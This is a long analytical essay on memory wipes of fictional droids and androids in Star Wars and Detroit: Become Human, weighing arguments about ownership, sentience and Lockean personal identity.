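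C-3PO decides he can't let this go any further, so he pins the spy against the memory wipe station and starts the procedure on both of them. He relives his memories as they disappear. Afterwards he politely asks R2-D2 to direct him to an astromech named R2-D2. He then introduces himself and suggests that they go and program binary loadlifters, which he later remembers as his first job.

Organa has already decided that C-3PO will lose his memory, but C-3PO chooses when, and he gives the loss a purpose of his own. Cooper and Ponce clearly want readers to mourn his memories. Yet C-3PO also wipes the spy by force, R2-D2 smashes the spy's head afterward, and the story treats the spy's loss as a victory. A reader could easily conclude that wiping a droid is sad when the droid is a friend and acceptable otherwise.

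"Stories in the Sand", a short story by Griffin McElroy, appeared in a 2017 anthology also called *From a Certain Point of View*. It is set during the 1977 film, among the Jawas, the scrap traders who sell the two droids to Owen Lars. In Alpaugh's account, Jot, the Jawa who erases captured droids, realises how important R2-D2 is to the rebellion and leaves his mind intact. Shortly afterwards, Owen orders R2-D2's memory wiped.

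Jot shows more mercy than Organa or Owen, though he isn't R2-D2's long-term owner, only a worker with a routine task and some discretion over it. But in Alpaugh's telling, he spares R2-D2 because the droid matters to a human war, a reason that wouldn't protect an ordinary droid carrying nothing important.

| Work | Consent | Reason | Reaction | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Rise of Skywalker* (2019) | C-3PO agrees under pressure | To get a forbidden translation | He takes a last look at his friends | R2-D2 restores most of his memories |
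| "Memory Loss" (2014) | Organa orders the wipe, but C-3PO starts it himself | To stop a spy from exposing the twins | C-3PO relives his past as it goes | None in the story |
| "Stories in the Sand" (2017) | The decision is Jot's | Erasing captured droids is his job | He spares R2-D2 for the rebellion's sake | R2-D2 needs none |

These works aren't equally good evidence about audiences. *The Rise of Skywalker* is a major film that a casual viewer could have seen. "Memory Loss" ran in the thirteenth issue of a British magazine, and "Stories in the Sand" is one story in a book for people who already know the 1977 film well. Someone who has watched only the films has seen Organa's casual order, Owen's threat and C-3PO's sacrifice, but doesn't know about Jot.

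Marvel's 2016 comic *The Phantom Limb* probably reached a fairly small audience too, but it comes closest to exploring what wiped droids think about their condition. Alpaugh describes several droids discussing their wipes, with C-3PO recounting the fragments he still remembers. Another droid suggests that wipes are harder on protocol droids, who are sentient enough to wonder why someone took their knowledge away. That makes Organa's order look crueller, since C-3PO would know that something was missing and could only guess why.

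### Whether backups make the loss less serious

If a droid has a backup, a wipe destroys only the memories made since the last copy. C-3PO loses little in *The Rise of Skywalker* because R2-D2 copied his memories before the mission. We Got This Covered says the copy was several days old and complains that the journey to translate the dagger makes little sense if you think about it too much. When C-3PO returns to base, R2-D2 insists that they are best friends, and C-3PO soon has his memories back. On John Locke's view, which ties personal identity to memory, this would bring back much the same C-3PO.

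C-3PO still loses something if the copy predates the mission, because it can't contain his decision in Babu's workshop or his last look at his friends. Once restored, he would have to learn from other people how brave he had been.

Accounts of how much he recovers also differ. The *R2-D2 Biography Gallery* has him "soon back to his old self", while the *C-3PO Biography Gallery* says he got back most of his memories, and Archivum's *C-3PO* refers to a large portion. SlashFilm's *Star Wars Is Still Trying To Explain A Major Rise Of Skywalker* compares two tie-in books. In Michael Kogge's junior novelization, the restored memories include the moment when C-3PO's maker fitted his eye and he saw R2-D2, so they go back to before Organa's wipe. In Marc Sumerak's *The Secrets of the Wookiees* (2023), C-3PO says he is still recovering and has no memory of the Clone Wars. He describes how the Republic's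 soldiers turned on their Jedi commanders and calls it ghastly. Unusually for a droid, he is relieved that someone wiped that period from his mind, though he can hardly judge what else he lost.

Backups make a wipe less destructive, but they don't settle who should be allowed to order it. Owners might even be more willing to erase a droid if they assume someone can always restore its memories. A copy helps only if whoever holds it decides to use it. The StarWars.com column suggests that R2-D2 was already keeping backups in the 2005 film, and Kogge's version seems to require this. If so, R2-D2 carried C-3PO's memories of Anakin and Padmé for about half a century without giving them back. Keeping the twins' secret would explain the first part of that silence, but Luke and Leia had known who their father was for about thirty years by the time C-3PO walked into Babu's workshop.

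## Kara's two resets in Detroit: Become Human

C-3PO usually has his friend R2-D2 nearby, who remembers him but keeps what he knows to himself. Kara comes home from the repair shop to two people who remember her: Todd, who broke her, and Alice, a frightened little girl who barely speaks.

### Todd's "accident"

Todd collects Kara one November afternoon from Android Zone, a shop in the Detroit suburbs. Blary's *Ouverture*, part of a French walkthrough of the game, describes the scene as so short that it hardly counts as a chapter. The player looks around the shop until Todd arrives. He tells the salesman that Kara is there because of "un accident de voiture idiot", a stupid car accident.

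The phrase suits Todd because an accident has no culprit, and calling it stupid makes it sound like a nuisance that has cost him money. The salesman has little reason to ask more, because his shop repairs products and he only needs to know what is broken. If a man brought a badly injured woman to a hospital with the same story, a competent nurse would want to speak to her alone. Questioning Kara would be pointless by the time Todd picks her up, because she has lost her memory.

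Even people who know what happened can use this vocabulary. Gamer Guides (2018), a walkthrough site, says that we first meet Kara after a reset that followed a "questionable incident" involving Todd and his daughter, which understates the fact that Todd smashed his housekeeper. Manderson, in *Meaning in Constructed Reality*, finds similar language in the game's opening chapter, where an android named Daniel takes a girl hostage after learning that her family plans to replace him. The police treat him as a malfunctioning machine, and Manderson argues that this denies him any feelings and keeps him classed as property. In Kara's case, the talk of accidents and repairs hides Todd's violence.

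The reset also removes Kara as a witness. *Programmed Pain* (Sexton, 2025), a dissertation on violence against robots in fiction, discusses an interrogation in which Connor, an android police detective, can probe the memory of an android whose owner had beaten it. The probe forces the android to relive the attack. The police could presumably have searched Kara's memory too and seen what Todd did to her, and perhaps what he did to Alice. They might not have cared, though, since Alice is also an android.

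If repair shops routinely reset badly damaged androids, a standard repair destroys the evidence whether or not Todd planned it.

The game also contains a police report saying that Kara had shown signs of aggression before Todd broke her. TV Tropes, a fan wiki about storytelling, says it is unclear whether this is true or Todd lied. If he lied, Kara was best placed to contradict him, but she has forgotten what happened. If he told the truth, she may already have been turning deviant, in which case the reset interrupted a rebellion that she then had to begin again.

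### Finding out by cleaning

Todd drives Kara from the shop to his house during the opening credits. Tompkins (2021), in *Acts of Becoming*, notes the landmarks they pass and a man begging in the street after losing his job to technology. The journey works well as an introduction because Kara has lost her memories. She is effectively as new to the city as the player, and neither of them knows what sort of man Todd is.

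At the house, Todd tells Kara to cook, clean and look after Alice. He shouts at her if she is slow coming in from the car. While doing the chores, she can find his Red Ice, an illegal drug, hidden in a packet of detergent. Todd then appears and warns her not to make him nervous. She can also find a gun in his bedroom and an advertisement for a child android, which hints that Alice is an android. But the chapter has only one outcome, according to the Detroit: Become Human Wiki, so a player can finish it without discovering that Todd broke Kara.

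How much Kara learns about Todd depends partly on Alice, who remembers the household as it was before the repair. If Alice likes her well enough, she gives Kara the key to a box whose contents include a photograph of Todd with his wife and his real daughter. If Alice remains distant, she stares coldly and leaves the room. The reset erased Kara's memory of their relationship, so the player has to win Alice's trust again. Asking about Alice's mother hurts the relationship, a mistake Kara would presumably have avoided with her memories intact.

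Some of what Kara learns by cleaning becomes useful within hours. That evening Todd turns on Alice, and Kara can take the gun only if she found it earlier. If she opened the window in Alice's room while tidying, the two can escape through it, which Gamepressure's *Detroit Become Human* walkthrough calls the fastest and safest way out. Kara has one afternoon to learn what a housekeeper who had lived there for months might already know.

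Kara has to disobey her orders before she can help Alice. The game shows these orders as orange text that she physically breaks through. If the player lets her keep obeying, Todd kills Alice and Kara's story ends. If she breaks through, the reset has kept her obedient for only a few hours.

### Zlatko's machine

Kara and Alice go on the run, and the next day they reach the house of a man named Zlatko, who is supposed to help androids escape. He tells Kara that he must first disable a tracking device inside her, using a machine in his basement. According to Kotaku Australia, this is a trick, and the machine wipes androids' memories and turns them into Zlatko's servants. One of them, a very large android called Luther, is already working in the house.

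The player can't avoid the trap. On the way down, noises from a row of cells distract Alice. The cells hold androids that the walkthroughs call "monsters". Kara has to walk past them and climb into the machine. Metal grips close on her, and Zlatko and Luther take Alice away.

Kara then has about a minute before the wipe is complete, according to Gamepressure's *Zlatko* walkthrough, and a progress bar on the basement screens shows how far the wipe has gone. To break free, she has to cause a short circuit. According to PowerPyx, another walkthrough site, she does this by pulling down a green cable, which knocks over a bottle of vodka, and pushing a small red cart into a lamp. If she manages both, she keeps her memories and has ten minutes to find Alice upstairs.

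If she fails, the player still controls her, but she is now Zlatko's servant. She goes to the living room, where Luther gives her an order, and carries a tray of food up to Zlatko's workshop. A bare android torso is lying at Zlatko's feet, and he tells her to get rid of it. She puts it in the storeroom next door.

In both houses, Kara goes straight from the reset to housework, which the player performs by pressing buttons. The chores seem fairly ordinary at first in Todd's house, but they are horrible at Zlatko's because the player knows why Kara is carrying the tray and she doesn't.

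### Ten minutes to remember

After the torso, a ten-minute countdown begins, and Kara searches the house for reminders of her life before the machine. According to Gamer Guides, six should be enough to restore her memory, after which there are no more to find. Some reminders are available to every player, but others depend on earlier choices.

| What Kara examines | What it brings back | Earlier choice required |
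|---|---|---|
| Coat rack or coffee table | Her arrival at Zlatko's house | None |
| Mirror | The change she made to her appearance | None |
| Cells in the basement | Alice stopping to listen to the noises | None |
| A pipe | Todd's drug habit | None |
| Gap in the last door upstairs | The sight of a child | None |
| *Alice in Wonderland* | Alice's bedroom | She looked at the book while cleaning |
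| Fireplace | A night in an abandoned house | She took shelter there |
| Television news | Her escape across a motorway | She escaped that way |
| Magazine | Her escape from the police | She got away unseen |

The copy of *Alice in Wonderland* is the cleverest of these, because a small act of attention to a child later helps Kara recover herself. Looking at Alice's book in Todd's house has no practical use, though it makes Alice like Kara a little more. Readers of PowerPyx worked out that the copy at Zlatko's brings back a memory only if the player looked at the first one.

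All but one of these memories date from after the repair shop. The pipe could remind her of something older, since she presumably saw Todd smoking before he broke her, but players will connect it with the Todd they have met. Kara can find out that he attacked her, but she doesn't get the memory back. She can therefore undo the second reset in ten minutes, while the first seems to be permanent. Perhaps a professional workshop wipes memory more thoroughly than a basement machine. A memory hunt is also easier to write when the player has seen the scenes.

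If time runs out, Luther brings Alice to Zlatko and Kara remains reset. Her body is undamaged and she can still carry trays, but her story ends. TV Tropes' *Developers Foresight / Detroit* page describes a rare ending that appears only if all three of the game's protagonists drop out early. Kara meets this condition if she has died or if Zlatko has reset her, so a reset has the same effect on the plot as her death.

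### Playing the one who forgets

*Revenge of the Sith* shows Organa ordering C-3PO's wipe but not the procedure itself. In Zlatko's basement, the player has to act during Kara's wipe and may feel responsible for what she loses if they fumble the controls.

The player also remembers everything. A viewer can know more than a character too, but the player uses that knowledge to save Kara. She has no reason to examine a children's book by the fire, but the player remembers Alice's bedroom and walks her over to the book. In *The Rise of Skywalker*, R2-D2 restores C-3PO's memory from a stored copy. At Zlatko's, the player does something similar for Kara from their own memory, under a time limit.

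This should make it harder to think of Kara's memory as Zlatko's property. The player has spent hours building those memories with her, while Zlatko became her owner by fraud only a few minutes earlier. Tompkins argues more broadly that controlling the three androids gives players an "empathetic understanding" of what minorities have faced. But Tompkins is mainly interested in whether that understanding carries over to race in the United States, and an argument based on how a game is built can't establish what its players feel.

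Button presses can also weaken the player's sympathy. Sexton complains that the scenes of domestic violence in Kara's story turn into a mini-game because players are busy matching prompts, and that this distances them from the violence. The memory hunt has a similar weakness. It is frightening the first time, but it is also a search for hidden objects, which players have learned to enjoy in other games.

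Sexton also objects to the flowcharts. At the end of each chapter, the game shows every path the player took or missed. Anyone who wants to complete the chart has to go back and choose the cruel options too, so leaving Kara reset becomes an item on a checklist. In the comments under PowerPyx's walkthrough, one player describes deliberately standing still, twice, after bringing Zlatko his dinner, and asks why the right boxes haven't unlocked.

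Kotaku Australia's critic objects to the scene itself and groups it with scenes in two earlier games by David Cage. In *Heavy Rain*, a man can drug a journalist called Madison and tie her up in his basement, and in *Beyond: Two Souls*, men in a bar try to rape a sixteen-year-old girl. The critic calls this "controllable helplessness" and says that Cage endangers women to give the player something exciting to do. On this reading, the reset is mostly another way to threaten Kara, and Cage could have replaced it with a physical threat such as a saw.

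Some readers replied that Kara escapes on her own. That's a fair point about the plot, but it doesn't answer the complaint that Cage keeps putting women in basements. If the critic is right, the scene can also teach less about memory, because a player may hate Zlatko for trapping a woman and kidnapping a child without ever wondering whether a lawful owner should be able to erase her memory.

### Connor's replacement bodies

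Connor belongs to CyberLife and can die several times in the game. Each time, CyberLife sends an identical Connor to continue the investigation. The only visible sign of the replacement is the serial number on his uniform, which goes up by one.

Accounts of what happens to Connor's memory differ. Sexton says that CyberLife uploads it to the new body and that Connor keeps all of it. In the student project *Posthuman (Im)Mortality*, Delaney (2019) says that he loses memories through repeated deaths, which keeps him a more "stable machine" and makes him less likely to get the chance to become deviant. If Delaney is right, Connor would come back with enough memory to do his job but be somewhat less likely to refuse it. This would help CyberLife much as regular wipes in Star Wars help owners by keeping droids from thinking for themselves.

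CyberLife preserves Connor's memory because it needs a detective who remembers the case. Nobody at the repair shop saves Kara's, perhaps because she can do housework without it. Preserving a memory can serve an owner as well as erasing one, so preserving Connor's doesn't show that CyberLife respects his claim to his past.

Connor's partner, the police lieutenant Hank Anderson, takes the deaths harder than Connor does. The copying at least mostly works, but Hank has still watched Connor die. Each replacement reminds him of the death of his young son, Cole. "But humans don't come back," he tells Connor. If Connor dies too often, Hank may kill himself.

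Delaney concludes from Connor's returns and Kara's recovery at Zlatko's that shutting an android down isn't the same as death if someone later repairs it. That seems right for a body that is switched off and on again, but less convincing for a reset. After the repair shop, Kara has a working body but no access to her earlier life. If continuity of memory makes someone the same person, repairing her body doesn't bring back the Kara whom Todd broke.

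### The short film that began with a fault

The idea that awareness in an android is a defect goes back to "Kara", a short film that Quantic Dream showed at the Game Developers Conference in March 2012. The studio made it to demonstrate its new graphics software on the PlayStation 3. Robotic arms assemble an android while an unseen operator tests her. She says that she can keep house, cook, mind the children, speak 300 languages and serve as a sexual partner, and that her battery will last 173 years.

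At first Kara is happy to exist. When she learns she will be sold, she becomes frightened and angry, and the operator takes this for a bug and starts to dismantle her. Delaney (2019) notes in *Kara* that he stops only when she shows that she is afraid of dying. He breaks the rules by sparing her, but still has her boxed up for sale with four others of the same model.

A reset wouldn't have helped the operator much, because the android in the film has been running for only a few minutes and has almost no past to erase. Wipes restrain Star Wars droids because their independence grows with experience, but her awareness can't have built up over years of service.

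This matters for the game if she is the same Kara. The Detroit: Become Human Wiki mentions another candidate, a dying android whom Markus, the game's third protagonist, hears singing the Japanese song from the film. But Delaney points to character notes in the game's extras that identify Todd's Kara as the one in the film, and TV Tropes says Quantic Dream later confirmed this. According to the same page, Cage began the game because he wondered what happened to her next.

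If so, the shop erased Kara's memory of pleading for her life, and she still became deviant the same evening. Her capacity to refuse seems to survive the loss of her memories, much as C-3PO's fussiness survives Organa's wipe. That makes resets a poor way of controlling androids, but they still do harm, since Kara no longer knows that she argued for her life in the factory and won.

### Whether the game condemns resets

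The game presents what Zlatko does as wrong. The player spends the chapter trying to stop or undo it, and the walkthroughs all treat a permanent reset as failure. According to Kotaku Australia, the android who hosts the game's main menu scolds a player who fails to save Kara and Alice. Zlatko's victims also kill him. If Kara has freed the damaged androids from the basement, they do it, and otherwise Luther shoots him. One PowerPyx reader noticed that Luther says he is sorry about "the little one" if Kara stands near him for a few moments after escaping the machine, so Zlatko doesn't fully control Luther even before he rebels.

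The game keeps a running score of public opinion, which represents what people in the story think. Sexton notes that the score drops if Kara kills Todd, her owner, while protecting Alice. This rule looks less favorable to androids who resist, but the rest of the chapter leaves little doubt that the story is written to favor Kara, even if the fictional public sides with her owner.

Todd's case is less clear. He is plainly a villain, perhaps too plainly. Goomba Stomp criticises him as a stereotype, a poor, overweight drug user whose wife has left him, and says his violence towards Alice is unexplained and there to create drama. If so, it is easy to blame Todd for everything and overlook the shop that reset Kara. The people there seem to have no grudge against her. They took in a broken android and returned a working one without her memories, and nobody later questions whether they should have.

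So the game shows a reset as ordinary upkeep, carried out by a respectable business for a paying customer, which supports the first step of the training claim. But the next scene is an afternoon in Todd's house, where an attentive player finds out what the repair covered up, so it is hard to call the game's portrayal an endorsement. The most natural reading is that routine resets are dangerous because they let men like Todd start again with a victim who doesn't know them. This criticism applies less clearly to a decent owner who has the same thing done after a real car accident.

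The recoverable memories weaken this criticism in one way. A player who breaks out of Zlatko's machine never sees a reset completed, and one who finds six objects in time sees Kara lose her memory and regain it within a few minutes. Neither player sees her lose it permanently, and both could reasonably conclude that a determined android can overcome a reset.

Kara's memories return when a book reminds her of Alice, or a fire reminds her of a cold night they spent together. Zlatko has no say in it, and nobody restores them from a backup that an owner has decided to keep. This makes them seem more like her own than C-3PO's memories, which depend on R2-D2 having kept a copy. But Kara recovers only the memories lost in the reset that the player fights. Whatever she knew before Todd broke her, including how she first met Alice, stays lost.

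## What critics and philosophers have argued

Neither Owen Lars nor the salesman at Android Zone ever has to defend a memory wipe, because nobody in their stories asks them to. If someone did, the obvious defence would be that the machine belongs to its owner. Set out in steps, it goes like this:

1. The machine is its owner's property.
2. The machine's memory is part of the machine.
3. An owner may alter any part of what he owns.
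4. So the owner may erase the machine's memory.

The conclusion follows if "property" means the same thing throughout. As a legal claim, the first premise is true in both works, since Owen paid for R2-D2 and CyberLife sells androids in shops. But the conclusion is about what an owner is morally entitled to do, and human beings have also been legal property. The argument works only if a person can rightly own the machine.

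### Whether anyone can rightly own a droid

Most critics who write about droids attack this premise. In a December 2015 essay for the Washington Free Beacon, Last reasons from how the droids behave. Luke praises R2-D2's devotion, and Last thinks devotion implies a choice to stay. C-3PO dreads deactivation, so he seems to understand something like death. Owners would not need restraining bolts if droids never wanted to leave. Last concludes that C-3PO is a person and therefore a slave. Pop Culture Detective's 2020 video essay reaches the same conclusion more directly, by defining slavery as a property relationship that gives one intelligent being absolute power over another. The economist Paul Krugman, quoted in Mad Sociologist Blog's *The Sociology of R2D2* (2016), calls droids "in effect, people" and complains that even the good guys treat them as indentured servants.

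Last's point about devotion is weak, since people call dogs devoted too. The restraining bolts are better evidence, because R2-D2 does leave once Luke removes the one on him. Oddly, Last never mentions memory wipes, although he discusses the six films that existed at the time and two of them contain an order for one.

The usual reply to the comparison with slavery is that people made the droids. Alien Djinn Romances (2016), a blog post answering Last, objects that slave owners on Earth did not manufacture their slaves. A reader commenting on Alpaugh's essay goes further and says that droids are sentient but that their purpose justifies owning them.

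Making something doesn't obviously give anyone this kind of right over it, or parents would own their children. Even if designing something did, Owen wouldn't have that right over C-3PO, because Anakin designed him and Owen bought him from scrap traders. L3-37 is an even harder case because, as Pop Culture Detective points out, she used to be an astromech and upgraded herself. If makers own what they make, she has a decent claim to at least some of her own parts.

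The same reader argues that droids can't be oppressed until they can reproduce. In *Is C-3PO Alive?*, the philosophers Swanson and Schwitzgebel (2018) answer a similar objection by pointing to mules and to people who choose not to have children. They think a robot like C-3PO would be alive, since it uses energy and other resources to pursue its own ends. That wouldn't settle who may own it, because farmers own cattle and corn. One of their readers suggests a more useful distinction, between being alive and having a life. Unlike a corn plant, C-3PO has a life that someone could tell a story about, and a memory wipe takes away his knowledge of that life.

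A columnist in Hot Air's *Star Wars and slavery* (2016) considers whether an owner could avoid the problem by building a droid that wants to serve, and settles on "Maybe." But reliably loyal droids wouldn't need restraining bolts, or wipes to keep them obedient. In *Return of the Jedi*, a droid overseer tells R2-D2 that he will soon learn some respect. Last takes this as proof that droids have free will, because otherwise someone could just program the respect in. A writer in Speculative Faith's *Pretense or Reality* doubts that anyone could build a sentient machine, but admits to having always been bothered by the film's droid torture chamber for much the same reason.

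### The defence that droids only imitate feeling

An owner could better defend memory wipes by denying that the machine has a mind. In *Attack of the Clones*, Obi-Wan says that if droids could think, "there'd be none of us here," though in the same film C-3PO complains that R2-D2 thinks too much for a mechanic. Gibbons and colleagues find Obi-Wan's remark ungrateful, given how often R2-D2 has risked himself for the Jedi, and suspect that he believes it because it is convenient.

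The National Humanities Center's *Challenges for a Humanoid Robot* (2011) offers a better version of the defence. A metal coil can contract in the cold and close a circuit without feeling cold, so detecting a change is different from having a sensation. R2-D2's whimper might then be only an alarm. The essay makes clear that a convincing squeal isn't enough to show that a robot has sensations, but it leaves open whether somebody could build one that does.

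An extract from the book *Star Wars Psychology*, in Civilian Reader's *Excerpt* (2015), describes people who cut open live animals and marvelled at how well they imitated pain. Their mistake shows how easily people can believe that the pain they cause isn't real, though it doesn't prove that anyone is wrong about droids. The extract also notes, as evidence on the other side, that C-3PO appears to feel no pain when he loses his head in *Attack of the Clones*.

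Unlike a real animal, whose inner life is a fact to be discovered, C-3PO has whatever inner life the films give him, and the film-makers haven't been consistent. Pop Culture Detective complains that they want to "have it both ways," asking audiences to cry over a favourite droid and cheer when soldiers blow up battle droids by the hundred. An essay on droids in the magazine Nautilus observes that even the battle droids cry out. It also cites a 2007 survey of more than 2,000 people, led by the psychologist Heather Gray, as evidence that we judge whether something has a mind by whether it can plan and whether it can feel. The main droids do both on screen, so a viewer needs a reason to think they have no minds.

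If droids really feel nothing, the owner's argument is strong. Erasing C-3PO's memory would harm only people who wanted something he knew. Some critics would still object. Reel World Theology's *Imago Droid* argues that our treatment of created beings reveals more about us than about them, so a person might be wrong to enjoy R2-D2's apparent distress even if R2-D2 felt nothing. That is a reason to dislike the chuckling and the torture chamber, but a much weaker reason to object to a wipe done quietly and for a sensible purpose.

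### Whether memory is just another part

A machine's memory is physically part of the machine, but it also holds information that may matter to other people. When Owen orders R2-D2's memory erased, the erasure would destroy a message Leia recorded for Obi-Wan. Buying a second-hand desk doesn't entitle the buyer to burn a stranger's letters he finds in the drawer, at least if he knows who they are for.

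Alpaugh distinguishes what a droid's maker programs into it from what the droid picks up informally, and notes that owners can remove what it picks up. An owner who thinks he bought a translator paid for the programming. He can hardly say he also bought memories the droid formed later, though he might say they belong to him because he owns the droid, as apples belong to whoever owns the tree.

The more serious difficulty is that memory may be what makes someone a particular person. The critic at Looper wrote in 2026 that the philosopher John Locke would surely call a memory wipe a kind of death. In a chapter on identity that he added to *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* in 1694, Locke distinguishes a "man," a living human body, from a "person," a thinking being that can consider itself the same thing at different times and places. He argues that consciousness joins the earlier person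 to the later one, so a person extends as far back as he can be conscious of past thoughts and actions as his own.

Locke imagines the soul of a prince entering a cobbler's body and bringing with it the consciousness of the prince's past life. He thinks everyone can see that this man would be the same person as the prince, accountable only for the prince's actions, though his neighbours would still take him for the cobbler.

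C-3PO's case is roughly the reverse. After Organa's wipe, his friends see the same gold droid, but he can't remember Anakin's workshop or Padmé's wedding. By Locke's standard, the droid on the diplomatic ship is a different person from the one Anakin built, and no later person continues the first one's life. The critic calls this "death", which seems a fair word for it.

Locke considers the objection that people survive amnesia. He asks whether he would still be the one who had done certain things if he lost the memory of those parts of his life "beyond a possibility of retrieving them." He answers that "I" in that case refers only to the man, and that the same man could be different persons at different times. He thinks the law reflects this distinction, since a sane man is not punished for what he did while mad.

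Locke's standard depends on whether the lost memories can be retrieved. By that standard, Zlatko's reset needn't end Kara, because she can get her memories back, but the reset at the repair shop probably does. C-3PO's loss in *The Rise of Skywalker* is less clear, because R2-D2 has a copy of his memories that C-3PO can't access himself.

Many people find Locke's answer to the amnesia objection hard to accept. If a woman wakes in hospital unable to remember her marriage, her husband usually thinks that something terrible has happened to his wife, not that she has died and a stranger has taken her place.

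In his 1970 paper "The Self and the Future," Bernard Williams made a similar point from the first-person perspective. Suppose someone tells you that you will be tortured tomorrow, but that you will lose all your memories first. Most people would still be afraid, which is strange if they believe they will no longer exist by then. Similarly, if Organa had ordered Antilles to wipe C-3PO and then melt him down slowly, C-3PO would presumably have found the melting worse, so he must expect in some sense to survive the wipe.

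In 1785, Thomas Reid used ordinary forgetting to challenge Locke's view that personal identity depends on memory. He imagined a general who remembers capturing an enemy flag as a young officer. The officer remembered being flogged as a boy for robbing an orchard, but the general has forgotten it. On Locke's view, the general is the same person as the officer, and the officer is the same person as the boy, yet the general is not the same person as the boy. Later philosophers fixed this by requiring only a chain of overlapping memories, which connects the general to the boy through the officer. This accounts for people who gradually forget their childhoods, but not for a droid who loses everything at once, because no memories overlap across the wipe.

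If a technician loaded R2-D2's backup of C-3PO into two protocol droids, both would remember serving Leia. They can't both be C-3PO if there is only one of him, so having his memories can't be enough to make a droid C-3PO.

These objections make it reasonable to doubt that a wipe is literally death, but they don't make it harmless. A surgeon who deliberately gave a healthy patient total amnesia couldn't excuse it by pointing out that the patient survived. Asher-Perrin's comparison with a concussion therefore holds up better than the comparison with killing, because it doesn't depend on any theory of identity, though it does assume that the machine is someone who can be harmed.

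### Preventing a malfunction

People often can't do as they like with what they own, although the owner's argument also assumes they can. In many countries, for example, it is illegal for people to starve their own dogs. The reader who defended droid ownership under Alpaugh's essay called droids "highly intelligent space pets" to make owning them sound innocent, but the comparison weakens the owner's case because a pet's owner has to consider the animal's interests.

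An owner might defend memory wipes as a way to keep the machine safe. Sabriel, a commenter on Slashdot's *The Plight of Star Wars Droids* (2013), gives the most detailed version of this defence, arguing that wipes keep a droid from developing a mind and that most owners want "compliant tools, not resentful slaves" who might demand wages or turn on them. Sabriel makes an exception for C-3PO and R2-D2, arguing that they have been running for so long that erasing them would be just like erasing a human.

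In the forum thread *The Plight of Droids*, Endrik Tenebris points out a circularity in the argument that droids may be bought and sold because they aren't sentient. If they aren't sentient because their owners keep wiping them, Tenebris asks, is it wrong to keep wiping them? Owners can't cite a droid's lack of a mind as an independent fact when their own maintenance prevents it from developing one.

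An owner could reply that preventing someone from coming into existence usually wrongs no one, and that a factory-new droid may have no interests for a wipe to damage. This defense works if the wipe happens before the droid has become someone. But in the older *Star Wars* stories, owners often wipe a droid because of a quirk, such as a habit of screaming in battle. Such a quirk may be the first sign that the droid has become someone, and the owner has the most to lose by recognizing it.

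Anyone threatened by a dangerous droid has a reason to stop it, and that reason has little to do with ownership. Safety can count for or against what the owner wants. The Republic, for example, wanted R2-D2 wiped for everyone's safety when his owner didn't. Safety also justifies only the measures it requires. If switching the droid off or removing one faulty habit would be enough, a full wipe needs some other justification.

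Daniel Wallace's *The New Essential Guide to Droids* (2006), which Gibbons and colleagues quote, describes people seizing unowned droids, wiping them by force and selling them at public auctions. The wipe helps turn an unowned droid into property, so the argument from ownership can't justify it without assuming the ownership that the auction is supposed to establish.

### Organa's defence and the people who kept their memories

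Organa has a much better excuse than Owen or Todd, because he is protecting two newborn children.

In *Of Battle Droids and Zillo Beasts*, a chapter in a collection on Star Wars and philosophy, Okapal (2015) uses the films to distinguish moral considerability, relevance and significance. Philosophers usually take considerability to mean that a being counts at all, and significance to mean how much it counts. With that distinction, Organa can admit that C-3PO's memories matter for C-3PO's own sake and still think two children's lives matter more.

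Organa, Obi-Wan and Yoda knew who the twins were, as C-3PO did, but they kept their memories. So did Owen, who knew enough about Luke's father to be frightened by the resemblance. Living minds could also reveal the secret, as in *Return of the Jedi*, when Vader finds out that Luke has a sister by sensing it in Luke's thoughts.

Organa may have had only C-3PO's memory erased because the others could keep a secret. Organa would probably say so himself, and he does spare R2-D2, a droid he thinks discreet. R2-D2's case also shows that the rule can't simply be that living beings keep their memories and droids lose them. Organa may also have had no means of erasing a human memory, but that would mean C-3PO lost his because erasing it was convenient.

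A better comparison is a talkative human midwife who attended the twins' birth. Organa would surely have begun by explaining the stakes and asking her to promise silence. If he didn't trust her, he could have sent her somewhere remote, as Obi-Wan and Yoda went into hiding. He might have considered a memory-erasing drug only if all that failed, and he would probably have erased only a single night. Organa tries none of these steps with C-3PO. A narrower wipe was possible, since Cad Bane removes only the memory of a kidnapping, but Organa has all of C-3PO's memory erased, including years in which the droid learned nothing dangerous about the twins.

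C-3PO might not have talked if someone had explained the danger. Gamble's *Individuality vs. Conformity*, a student essay with a kinder view of the heroes, opens with the scene on the Death Star where C-3PO lies, unprompted, to a squad of stormtroopers to get them out of the room. Gamble thinks he has picked up the habit from his rebel friends. But that scene takes place about two decades after the wipe, and lying in a panic is easier than keeping a secret for years. In the novelization, he can't wait to tell Leia everything. Even so, Organa never explains the danger to him or gives him a chance to keep the secret.

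The children's safety might justify erasing some memories, but it would justify erasing the midwife's as well as the droid's. It doesn't explain why nobody tells C-3PO about the danger or asks him to promise secrecy, which his status as property easily explains.

Gamble argues that the rebels generally treat droids as companions and let them become individuals, while the Empire uses them as tools. He admits that Leia switches C-3PO off when the droid annoys her. His evidence is mostly of affection, such as Luke's panic when a swamp creature swallows R2-D2. But people can be very fond of someone they think they are entitled to erase. Organa, for example, gives instructions to treat the droids well a few words before he orders the wipe.

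### Critics of *Detroit*

Scholars of *Detroit: Become Human* have written more about freedom and race than about memory, but some of their work bears on ownership. Schubert, in *Liberty for Androids!*, describes the game's society as a system of "quasi-slavery" in which people regard androids as mere objects. He objects to the wall that Kara and Markus break through when they become deviant, because it makes free will look like something an android either has or lacks. He prefers to think of agency as an ability that people exercise under sometimes severe constraints.

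The difference matters for resets. If androids become free all at once when the wall breaks, Todd could say that Kara was still an appliance on the afternoon he collected her. On Schubert's view, Kara may already have some agency while she is deciding, between chores, how to approach Alice, so Todd's claim to her looks doubtful well before she disobeys him.

*Detroit Become Human as Philosophy* (2022), a handbook chapter, finds in the game an implicit argument against speciesism, the view that a being matters morally because of its species. It also finds an argument that a being must suffer and struggle to develop second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires, such as wanting not to want a cigarette. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt thought that freedom of the will depends on these desires. If so, a reset might take from Kara not only some facts but also the struggles through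 which she was becoming free. But that theory fits badly with her story, because she breaks free within hours of coming home with almost no past.

Cage has denied that the game has any "big message to humanity." He told an interviewer that his story was about androids who want to be free, and that people were welcome to see parallels. Schubert considers this denial irrelevant to what the game does, and finds constant references to the American civil rights movement, including androids standing at the back of the bus. He complains that little thought went into the game's use of this history. Players who follow these references will probably come away thinking about Martin Luther King rather than about who should control a machine's memory.

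### What critics can and can't show about audiences

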